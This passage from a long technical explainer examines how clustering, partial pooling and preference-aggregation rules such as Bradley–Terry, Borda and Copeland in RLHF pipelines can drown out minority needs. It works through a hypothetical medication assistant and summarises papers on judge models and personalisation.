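(1 − p)L² / 16

The second formula follows from the first. Each half holds 50% of the majority, and the two halves' averages are L/2 apart, so the split saves ½ × ½ × (L/2)², multiplied by the majority's share of the data.

The minority therefore gets its own cluster only if p is greater than L²/(16d²). If L and d are both 1, the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%:

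| Minority share | Error saved by isolating the minority | Error saved by halving the majority | Result with two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.061 | Minority merged |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.059 | Minority merged |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.056 | Minority separate |

When people with kidney disease make up 2% of the data, splitting the majority in half reduces the error three times as much as isolating the minority. K-means therefore separates terse questions from wordy ones, a trivial difference, and puts the people with kidney disease in one of those clusters. They make up about 4% of that cluster, so the majority will outvote them when the pipeline ranks the answers.

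The threshold depends heavily on distance, falling to 1.6% if the minority is twice as far away and rising to 25% if it is half as far. Rare medical needs may well fall below the threshold, because a user can state one in a few words of an otherwise ordinary question.

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which researchers call the uniform effect. With two clusters, it maximises the product of the clusters' sizes and the squared distance between their centres. An even split gives the largest product of sizes, about 13 times that of a split into 2% and 98%. Some remedies give more weight to points in small clusters, but this also gives outliers more influence.

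Using more clusters also helps. With three clusters in the kidney example, the threshold falls to about 1.2% and the 2% minority gets its own cluster, because splitting the majority a second time reduces the error less than the first split did. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows the same effect in data with three groups of unequal size. K-means missed the small groups when it had three clusters, the true number, but with six it found them and split the large group into four. Real questions also differ in language, tone, length and the drug they concern, and each difference gives k-means another way to split the majority. The company may therefore need a very large k before k-means puts the people with kidney disease in their own cluster.

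Another remedy is to record the need explicitly. Suppose the company adds a column that holds 1 if the user mentions kidney disease and 0 otherwise, then standardises it, which means rescaling it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two values becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), or about 7 for a 2% minority. With this distance as d in the first formula, isolating the minority saves exactly 1, however rare it is. Halving an evenly spread column, standardised the same way, saves only about 0.75. Isolating the minority therefore saves more, but only because someone thought of kidney disease in advance. A column for any other rare feature, however trivial, would have the same advantage.

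### Software that removes small clusters

A small group can also lose a cluster that it already has. *Small Is Not Dead* (Weiss, 2026) examines e-means, a fast version of k-means in the embedding software library FAISS. At regular intervals, the method removes every cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of points and uses its centre to split a large cluster. With 100 clusters, any group with under 0.1% of the data could lose its cluster.

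The rule is useful because it prevents very small clusters. On one large embedding dataset, about a quarter of the clusters had fewer than ten points without the rule, and almost none did with it. Most of the small clusters in such data are redundant.

Weiss tested what happens when they aren't, using 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80. The number of clusters was correct, at 23, and each distant group began with its own centre. In all ten runs, e-means removed all three centres from the distant groups and reused them among the large groups. Weiss then added a condition that spares a small cluster if it lies far from every other centre, and all three distant groups kept their clusters in every run. On ordinary embedding benchmarks, the condition never prevented a removal, so it didn't change the results. According to *Revive What Pays* (2026), FAISS has since accepted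 a change that estimates both the gain and the loss from moving a centre.

A developer who uses such a library may never see a limit like this one. The limit would be a hidden value judgment in the strict sense, because whoever set it was thinking about computing error, not patients.

### Why small strata are noisy

If more clusters protect rare needs, the company could simply ask for hundreds. But it would then have fewer comparisons in each. When a stratum contains n comparisons and opinion is close to evenly divided, the margin of error on the share who prefer detailed answers is about 0.98/√n. If the company has 10,000 comparisons and splits them evenly, it gets these margins:

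| Clusters | Comparisons in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | ±2 points |
| 25 | 400 | ±5 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 50 | ±14 points |

Telling a 55% preference from an even split thus takes about 400 comparisons. Even then, a true 55% preference would pass the usual significance test only half the time, and an 80% chance of passing would require about 800 comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the less popular style would come out ahead about one time in five, and the assistant would then learn the wrong style for that stratum.

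This argument against very small strata holds mainly for weak preferences. If 80% of people with kidney disease want the detailed answer, 20 comparisons are enough to show that preference about four times out of five. A company that sets one minimum size for every stratum, such as 400 comparisons, excludes small groups with strong needs along with small groups that have no particular preference.

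### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small stratum's own data and ignoring it. The estimate for the stratum is a weighted average:

estimate = n/(n + κ) × the stratum's own result + κ/(n + κ) × the overall result

The constant κ (kappa) is the number of comparisons that the overall result counts for. Suppose users preferred the detailed answer in 70% of the 50 comparisons about kidney disease, but in only 45% of all comparisons:

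| κ | Weight on the stratum's own data | Estimated preference for detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 57.5% |
| 200 | 20% | 50% |
| 400 | 11% | 47.8% |

People with kidney disease get detailed answers if κ is below 200 and brief ones if it is above. This choice would barely affect a stratum with 5,000 comparisons, because its own data has a weight of 96% even when κ is 200. In effect, κ sets how much evidence a small group needs before the company treats it differently from everyone else.

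A standard way to choose κ is to divide the variance of a single comparison, which is about 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided, by the variance of the true preferences between strata. This makes κ 25 if those preferences typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and 400 if they differ by 2.5 points. Choosing κ therefore means making a claim about how much people's needs differ, which the company can check against its data.

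The standard κ minimises the squared error averaged over the strata, which is sensible but has two weaknesses here. If most strata are very similar, κ will be large and will pull the few that differ towards an average that doesn't fit them. It also treats errors of the same size as equally bad, although an answer that is too brief may harm a kidney patient more than one that is too long harms a healthy person.

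The company also chooses which questions to pool the kidney stratum with. If it chooses questions about other risky conditions, where 65% of users prefer detail, the estimate stays between 65% and 70% for any value of κ.

### Grouping people by what they prefer

All of these methods group questions, on the assumption that people who ask similar things want similar answers. Some researchers instead group people directly by the choices they make.

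Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, estimate each user's preferences as a list of numbers under the Bradley–Terry model. Their method links two users if the distance between their estimates, allowing for the uncertainty in both, is below a threshold. It then learns a policy for each user from their own comparisons and those of everyone linked to them. A higher threshold brings in more data, which reduces noise, but some of that data comes from people with different preferences, which adds bias.

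The allowance matters most for users with few comparisons. Their estimates are uncertain, so the method tends to leave them unlinked, whereas k-means would assign them to the nearest cluster anyway. In tests on synthetic data and on Reddit summaries, the gap between the method's policies and the best possible ones was 61% smaller than the gap for policies based on k-means. Collecting more data helped, especially when an extended version of the method chose comparisons to target the aspects of a user's preferences that were most uncertain. The remaining gap was 58% smaller than when the extra comparisons were random.

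*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, which sorts users into as many clusters as the deployer chooses. Each cluster gets its own reward model and robot control policy. A practical reason to keep the number low is that every extra policy for a device such as a medical exoskeleton must be validated before people can use it. The cost of regulatory testing can therefore determine how many kinds of user a product distinguishes.

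PREC also uses partial pooling, in which each user counts fully in their own cluster and a little in every other cluster. Suppose there are 30 users, and each has a weight of 0.1 outside their own cluster. In a cluster of three, the 27 outsiders together count as much as 2.7 members, so they supply nearly half the influence. In a cluster of 15, the 15 outsiders supply only 9%.

Without this leak between clusters, the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users was lower in all four test environments. The smallest drop was from 0.574 to 0.565, and the largest was from 0.481 to 0.364. Borrowing data from other clusters seems to have helped the users whose preferences it might have outweighed. But the users were simulated and differed only in how they weighed three features of a robot's movement, so they may have had more in common than real people do.

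Many developers would start from demographic groups instead, since surveys already collect age, country and politics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such groups predict people's judgments. A language model read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form clusters, the researchers assigned each person to the best-fitting of a few profiles, which they chose from 100 candidates to minimize total prediction error.

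Two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information in people's own ratings on DICES, a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, and 51% on OpinionQA, a US opinion survey. Eight clusters did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. On two other large datasets, about hate speech and moral judgments, clusters preserved much less.

Value clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping, with the same number of groups or fewer. Two clusters beat grouping by country on DICES, and four beat grouping by ideology on OpinionQA and by religiosity on the hate-speech data. The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives, though the method had no access to anyone's politics. The four DICES clusters cut across every demographic group almost evenly, so sorting those raters by demographics would have missed the disagreement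 that mattered most.

This is good evidence for using values to predict ratings, but not for dropping demographic data. Sorensen and colleagues point out that developers still need that data to measure whether some groups get worse results. Their clustering also minimises a total over all raters, as k-means does, so an outlook that 1% of people share has little effect on which profiles the clustering selects.

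### Choosing one principle to speak for a cluster

Once software has formed a cluster, a pipeline often keeps one item to represent it. Inverse Constitutional AI does this with the reasons behind preferences. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, such as choosing the more polite answer. The list can reveal biases in the data, and a language model can use it to label new pairs. The method works as follows:

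1. A language model looks at each preference pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. K-means clusters the embedded principles, because many are near-duplicates.
3. The method keeps one randomly selected principle from each cluster and discards the others.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data to see how many of the original choices it predicts.
5. The method keeps the principles that predict best, after dropping any that are relevant to less than 10% of the data.

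The number of clusters limits how many principles are tested. Findeis and colleagues warn that using too few clusters may leave good principles untested.

Henneking and Beger objected to the random selection because they found that many principles were too specific to the pair that prompted them. One was to prefer the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. If the draw picks such a principle, it misrepresents the rest of the cluster. They instead chose the principle closest to the cluster's centre, and asked the language model for more general principles in the first step.

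With both changes, the principles reproduced 73.8% of preferences instead of 71.2% on UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different scores, and 94% instead of 92% on synthetic data. On an ordinary sample of Anthropic's harmlessness data, accuracy stayed at about 60.6%. Henneking and Beger made the two changes together, so the results don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

Suppose a cluster contains 19 principles about giving clear safety information and one about warning people with kidney disease. A random draw gives the kidney principle a 5% chance of being kept. The newer rule, which picks the principle nearest the centre, probably gives it no chance, because the other 19 determine where the centre is. It represents the cluster better, but it is closer to majority rule than a random draw is.

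*Beyond Preferences* (2026) goes further by using a language model to summarise the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster. This captures more of the cluster's variation but still leaves out the principles at its edge. The method also ranks clusters by how close together their principles are, as a stand-in for consensus. A need that people describe in many different ways would rank low, even if they all agreed about it.

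The 10% rule in the original method would remove the kidney principle in any case. If the principle is relevant to only 2% of comparisons, it fails, even if it predicts all of them correctly. The rule is meant to remove principles like the one about hot sauce, but it relies on frequency alone, which can't distinguish a rare whim from a rare medical need.

### What happens to users with unusual tastes

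The effects of absorbing rare needs are easier to measure in recommender systems, which have served people with minority tastes for decades. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. When a person has few similar users, the system has less data for its predictions.

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, measured how much worse such users fare. They scored each user by how much their choices overlapped with everyone else's, and then divided the users into five equal groups. They compared a standard recommender with their own system, TALL, which combines several specialised models and adjusts how fast it learns from each user. The table shows the ranking score nDCG, on which higher is better:

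| Data | Standard: least mainstream fifth | Standard: most mainstream fifth | TALL: least mainstream fifth | TALL: most mainstream fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.473 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.077 | 0.151 |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.201 |

On the film and review datasets, the standard recommender scored about half as well for the least mainstream users as for the most mainstream. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because unusual tastes are harder to predict. But TALL improved the scores of both groups on all three datasets, so the standard recommender was serving unusual users worse than it had to.

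Training time was one cause. In one example, predictions for the most mainstream users were best after about 60 passes through the training data, while those for the least mainstream users took nearly 300. A developer who stops training when the average score levels off may stop too early for people with unusual tastes.

The gap narrowed on films but widened slightly on the other two datasets. Pan and colleagues follow a principle of the philosopher John Rawls and aim to improve the position of the worst-off, not to make everyone equal. By that standard, the wider gaps don't count as a failure. Someone who cared about equality would judge the same results less favourably.

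People who get poor recommendations may also leave. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. This difference doesn't prove that the recommendations drove them away, but it is consistent with a mathematical model in which they do. In the model, badly served users return less often, so the system learns less about them and serves them worse. Once the majority's share of users passes a threshold, the niche group eventually disappears. The threshold depends on how easily the system can tell the groups apart. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so a group with half the users was large enough to drive out the other half.

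Departures like these would affect the next round of clustering. If a group starts with 7% of users and loses half of them while everyone else loses a quarter, it makes up only 4.8% of those who remain. In the painkiller example, it would drop from above the 6% threshold to below it. In the company's new logs, the group would seem too small to deserve its own stratum.

Giving unusual users a separate system usually helps them. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) examined what happens when a recommender for niche tastes joins a general one. The average utility of niche users rose in 35 of 36 scenarios, by as much as 192%. Other users gained in only 7, with changes ranging from a 26% loss to a 4% gain. Most of their losses were small, but separating a minority can deprive the majority of useful data.

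### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Medical imaging researchers met the same problem before language models were widely used. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that affect a system's performance. Labels in medical datasets are coarse, so a single diagnosis can cover several conditions that look different on a scan. A system may do well on the diagnosis overall but badly on its most dangerous form. The paper found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

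It also found that simple clustering could help reveal such subsets. Clustering can therefore either expose a neglected group or absorb it, depending on the embedding and the number of clusters. Researchers have since developed training methods that protect the group with the worst results, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these methods typically assume developers already know the groups or can approximate them. The details developers have on record don't always match the cases where their systems fail.

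## Ranking the responses inside a group

Even a well-formed stratum can contain people who disagree about which response is better. Clustering may have merged a minority into it, or people with the same question may want different answers. The pipeline still learns one ranking for all of them. Which response ranks first depends on how the training method combines their preferences and on which responses it compares.

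### When a mild preference outvotes a strong need

Suppose that 90% of the users who ask complicated medication questions lean slightly towards detail and prefer the detailed answer in 60% of comparisons. The other 10% read with difficulty and can easily miss the one warning that matters in 240 words. They prefer the brief answer in 95% of comparisons and the detailed one in only 5%. The detailed style's overall share is:

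0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores the detailed style 0.18 points higher. The gap would be the same if every user chose the detailed style 54.5% of the time, because the data doesn't include who made each comparison.

Further training can turn this small lead into a near certainty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). The value of β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the assistant starts by using each style half the time, it will give detailed answers 54.5% of the time when β is 1, 86% when β is 10 and 97% when β is 20.

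Whether this helps users depends on what a wrong answer costs them. Assume that users prefer whichever style serves them better on each occasion, and that the wrong style costs a majority user 1 unit of welfare and a minority user 10. Detailed answers are right for a majority user 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, so giving them instead of brief ones gains 0.2 units. The same change costs a minority user 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. Averaged over everyone in the stratum:

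Gain to the majority: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

Loss to the minority: 0.1 × 9 = 0.90

Total welfare falls by 0.72 units per user, although detailed answers won the vote. They would be the better choice only if a wrong answer harmed a minority user less than twice as much as it harmed a majority user. The company can't work out that ratio from its comparisons because they record only the answer someone preferred.

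### Borda count and hidden context

If a group has only two responses, the one that wins more comparisons ranks first. To rank three or more, the company needs a rule for combining the results, and the Bradley–Terry model provides one, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a preference but is missing from the data, such as a user's reading ability. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its possible opponents.

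Suppose the assistant can also give just the dose, with no warnings. 55% of the users rank the detailed answer first, the brief one second and the bare dose last. The other 45% rank the brief answer first, the bare dose second and the detailed answer last.

| Answer | Wins against detailed | Wins against brief | Wins against bare dose | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
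| Brief | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Bare dose | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the detailed answer to each of the others, but the brief answer has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to the bare dose. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the brief answer first.

The proof uses the fact that the scores fit best when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. In this example, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for the brief answer, 0 for the detailed answer and −0.99 for the bare dose. The formula then predicts that the brief answer will beat the detailed one 63% of the time and the bare dose 82% of the time. The actual rates are 45% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but their average of 72.5% is correct. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match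 the order of the actual win rates.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a score for each response that can take any value, and the same number of comparisons for every pair. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the result may not hold if some pairs are compared more often than others.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those with strong but narrower support. That can protect a minority from an answer it can't use. Critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

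Many pipelines collect several votes on each pair, keep only the majority's choice and treat the other votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels implicitly follows a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Under this rule, the detailed answer comes first with two wins, and the brief answer has one. An engineer who adds a majority vote to clean up the labels therefore changes the winner. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives can act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral.

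Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who want detail falsely rank the brief answer last, its Borda count falls from 72.5% to 45%, and the detailed answer wins with 55%.

### Why comparisons can't show strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant that learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the feedback comes from students with high family incomes, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for these students but seriously hurts those who can't afford college without help.

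If users had accurately rated how much each answer helped them, the average rating would have been higher for answers that mention the grant. Comparisons don't allow this calculation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data.

They also show that Borda count instead converts each person's utility for a response into a percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses, then averages the percentiles. Someone who finds the detailed answer slightly tiresome and someone who can't use it at all therefore have the same influence if both rank it last. The two approaches agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but the Pell Grant matters far more to some students than to others.

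Ratings can lead a system to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Users can also exaggerate a rating more easily than a comparison. In the medication example, the company could instead ask pharmacists how much harm a missed warning causes. Researchers call the worst possible loss of welfare from learning from comparisons "distortion". It also matters when a pipeline combines its strata.

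### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

A response's win rate depends on its opponents, so whoever chooses the opponents influences the ranking. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO scores a response by its win rate against the responses the pipeline samples for comparison.

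Let s be the share of bare-dose answers among the sampled responses. If a comparison between two answers of the same kind counts as a tie, the detailed answer's lead over the brief one is:

0.05 − 0.5s

The detailed answer ranks first if bare doses make up less than 10% of the sample, and the brief answer does if they make up more. An engineer could move the share across 10% by adding a weaker model to the pool that writes the responses, without any change in users' preferences.

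Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording. If one of 12 sampled responses gives only the dose, its share is 8% and the detailed answer wins. Adding one paraphrase of the dose-only answer raises its share to 2 in 13, or 15%, and it wins instead.

Chen and colleagues prove that the sampling alone can put the best response in any place except last, even when the preferences have a clear majority order from best to worst. They construct such preferences for any number of responses above two.

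Sampling can't change the order when preferences are "strongly transitive", meaning that a response beats responses far below it in the ranking at least as decisively as it beats those just below it. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, where disagreement is only noise around shared scores, always have this property. Sampling can change the order when people want different things, as in the medication example, where everyone prefers the brief answer to the bare dose but only 55% prefer the detailed answer to the bare dose.

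Chen and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings of real responses, four to a prompt, and kept 4,924 that were strongly transitive and 118 that contained cycles. These counts suggest that cycles are rare, but they aren't a reliable guide to how often disagreement among users produces them. The study simulated disagreement by comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, instead of using different people's votes.

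Leaving out a pair can also change which response ranks first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes three groups of people who rank three responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. If the groups are equal in size, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A reward model trained without the comparison of A and C ranks A first, and one trained without the comparison of A and B ranks B first. The LLM-jp-4 pipeline compared only the best- and worst-scoring of four responses, which left out five of the six possible pairs.

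These effects can build up when a model writes the responses for its own next round of training. Chen and colleagues show that if preferences are strictly strongly transitive and each round also uses the latest model as its reference, the model eventually gives the top response every time. In the two-style example, a 54.5% preference would eventually lead the model to give everyone detailed answers.

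### One judge model instead of many raters

If humans rated the two styles, the brief answer would win 45.5% of comparisons. Suppose the company replaces its raters with one judge model that picks the detailed answer for every complicated question. Detailed answers would then win 100% of the new comparisons, and the data would no longer show any disagreement, even though a tenth of the users still need a brief answer.

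A common test of judge models, which compares their choices with the majority's, can hide this problem. If the company uses this test, the judge agrees with the majority 100% of the time, while a randomly chosen human vote agrees only 54.5% of the time, so the judge seems to outperform the people it replaced. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when human raters disagree, tests against such pooled labels often make judge models appear to match or surpass humans.

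Judge models may also agree with some people more than others. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three judge models with a pool of expert raters and a pool of crowd workers. When a judge agreed with the majority in only one pool, that pool was the crowd workers 54% to 58% of the time. The difference is modest, and the paper reports that two other measurement choices affected the judges' results more. Still, a company that validates its judge against crowd workers would get a higher agreement score than one that uses experts.

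Adding more judges doesn't replace the missing raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other, each of which 100 people had also answered. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

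The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, adding judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. The equivalent number of independent votes was also about two on a test of preferences between responses.

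*LLMAdBench* (2026), which is about advertising in chatbot answers, likewise found that a vote of eight judges matched human preferences about as well as the best single judge. A small model trained on human preferences did better than either.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of the 100 people. Even a panel of fully independent judges would therefore have become better at predicting the majority's view, without representing anyone else's.

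### Telling disagreement from noise

An even split in the data may reflect near-random choices, firm but opposing preferences, or a form that requires a choice from people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. The right response is to average out the noise in the first case, serve the groups separately in the second, and ask people more questions in the third.

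Two changes to data collection can distinguish indifference from lasting disagreement. Letting people abstain or declare a tie shows how many have no preference. Asking the same people twice reveals lasting disagreement, because people with firm preferences contradict themselves less often than they contradict each other.

The medication company could use the second method. Two randomly chosen users would disagree about a pair of answers 49.6% of the time, while one user asked twice about the same pair would change their choice 44.2% of the time. If everyone shared the same 54.5% preference, the two figures would be equal. The company would need several hundred repeated comparisons to reliably detect this 5.4-point gap, and it would have to space them out, since users who remember their first choice may repeat it. Repeated runs of a judge model wouldn't help, because they measure only the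 model's randomness.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with several acceptable responses. They worked in Malaysia, where a question about the year of independence can reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Language models wrote prompts on topics from local online discussions, and three responses to each. For each prompt, three people from a pool of 20 then marked every response as acceptable or not.

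The final data covered 107 prompts and 321 sets of judgments. In 70.1% of the sets, the judge accepted more than one response. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had support from a majority of the three judges, so a pipeline that kept a single winner would have discarded a response with majority support. The response in the third position won only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

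The 79% figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, not agreement about particular ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure does support the narrower point that a forced choice produces a winner even when people would have been content with several answers. Chua and colleagues also caution that their small sample can't represent Malaysia as a whole.

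### A simulation of preference averaging

If disagreement persists, separate reward models for people with different preferences may help. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. They programmed 20 raters to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. Each rater followed its assigned preference 80% to 85% of the time.

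They trained one reward model on all the comparisons, then sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a model for each. The table shows how often the models predicted the raters' choices:

| Group, as labelled in the paper | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (mode 0) | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority (mode 1) | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority (mode 2) | 40.3% | 73.1% |
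| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Separate models improved accuracy for every group and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. The gain in overall accuracy is too large to be due to chance. The reduction in the gap is less certain because the test set included only a quarter of the raters, which left roughly 80 comparisons per group and a margin of error of about 11 points on each group's accuracy.

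The simulation also can't show that majorities crowd out minorities, although Gopinadh and colleagues interpret it that way. Each of the three groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The single reward model did worse than chance, which suggests that it fitted the data badly for reasons other than averaging, and some of the improvement may come from fixing that. Real users would also be harder to sort, since few have one fixed preference about length and style.

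### Learning a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced along with their theorem, keeps a single model but gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model estimates an average score μ and a spread σ for each response. The chance of preferring A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

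The method was tested on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. Differences between responses, rather than the spread within each one, accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method had therefore detected the conflict between the two aims, even though the models weren't told which aim was behind each judgment.

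A developer can then choose responses cautiously by comparing the low ends of their score ranges. Suppose one response has an average score of 2 and a spread of 1.5, and another has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.3. The first has a 1st-percentile score of −1.5 and the second has one of 0.3, so a cautious developer would choose the second despite its lower average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this cautious rule to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. The cautious rule reduced this to 13.4% with the better of two versions of their method, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on the rule, because the same model scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of the prompts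 when it used average scores.

More recent work has tested the idea against people's disagreements. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings of a response often form separate clusters, and that its model's score distributions more often have several peaks when people are more polarised. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judge models to predict the whole distribution of human judgments. That could restore some of the disagreement that a single verdict removes, if developers still collect enough human judgments to train on.

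A range of scores doesn't identify who is at its low end, or why. Estimating the range also requires varied comparisons. With only two styles, the company's 54.5% could come from a small difference between narrow ranges or a larger difference between wide ones. The cautious rule also requires someone to decide how low in the range to look. Using the lowest 1% gives a very small group nearly a veto, while using the lowest 20% could miss the medication assistant's minority.

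### Personalising instead of aggregating

The alternative is to stop looking for one ranking. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on everyone's preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a single model will be direct with everyone. A personalised model could serve the 40% better without serving the rest worse. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on a benchmark of personalised writing and other tasks.

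Some practical objections are that current models already satisfy many people and that a separate model for each user would be expensive. Gârbacea replies that average satisfaction doesn't show which people a model serves badly, and that small add-ons to a shared model are cheap enough to run for thousands of users at once. People's preferences also change with mood and circumstances, which is a reason to adapt to the situation as well as the person.

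The objections about safety are harder to answer. A system that can predict what persuades someone can manipulate them, and one that always caters to their current views may keep them from changing their minds. It can also infer illnesses or political opinions from preferences that seem harmless. Gârbacea considers these risks manageable and points out that a single model has a related fault, since it pushes everyone towards the same norms. But the medication company would have to work out which users have trouble reading, and many people wouldn't want a company to keep a record of that.

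Personalisation also makes some people worse off if the system misidentifies them. In the medication example, giving everyone brief answers avoids the minority's loss of 0.90. Giving detailed answers only to the majority produces a further gain of 0.18. But if the system mistakes more than a fifth of the minority for majority users, the losses to those people exceed that gain, and brief answers for everyone are better.

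Users can also correct a bad choice themselves by asking again. Pásztor and colleagues train a model to produce a different answer after seeing its first one. In their example with three equal groups, the model reaches the user's favourite within three tries, compared with a 70% chance if it picks at random each time. This works for matters of taste, but someone whose first answer left out a warning doesn't know to ask for another.

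Gârbacea proposes limits on what a system may adapt. Tone, format and length can vary freely, sensitive topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety-critical information must be the same for everyone. The medication assistant's two styles differ in length, which the company may personalise under this scheme, but the brief answer also leaves out drug interactions, which can be critical to safety. Before it varies length by user, the company has to decide which warnings belong in every answer.

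## Deciding whether differences between groups count

Ranking within a stratum identifies the best of several similar responses but doesn't show whether one stratum's responses are better than another's. The between-stratum difference is the gap between two strata's average scores. Some pipelines discard it, some mix part of it back in, and some rank within strata and then restore it. The choice matters most when the model's own behaviour determines the stratum, because training could then move the model from a worse kind of response to a better one.

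### Comparing only responses of the same kind

A search agent is a language model that can look things up before it answers. It may search once in one response to a question and three times in another. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stratified GRPO* that responses with different numbers of searches aren't comparable. Their method sorts the responses to each question into strata by number of searches and applies the GRPO formula within each stratum, using that stratum's mean and standard deviation. A response with three searches is therefore compared only with other three-search responses to the same question.

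Suppose the medication company did the same with refusals and answers. The model produces two of each for one prompt, with these invented rewards:

| Response | Reward | Advantage within its stratum | Advantage among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.2 | −1 | −1.34 |
| Polite refusal | 0.4 | +1 | −0.45 |
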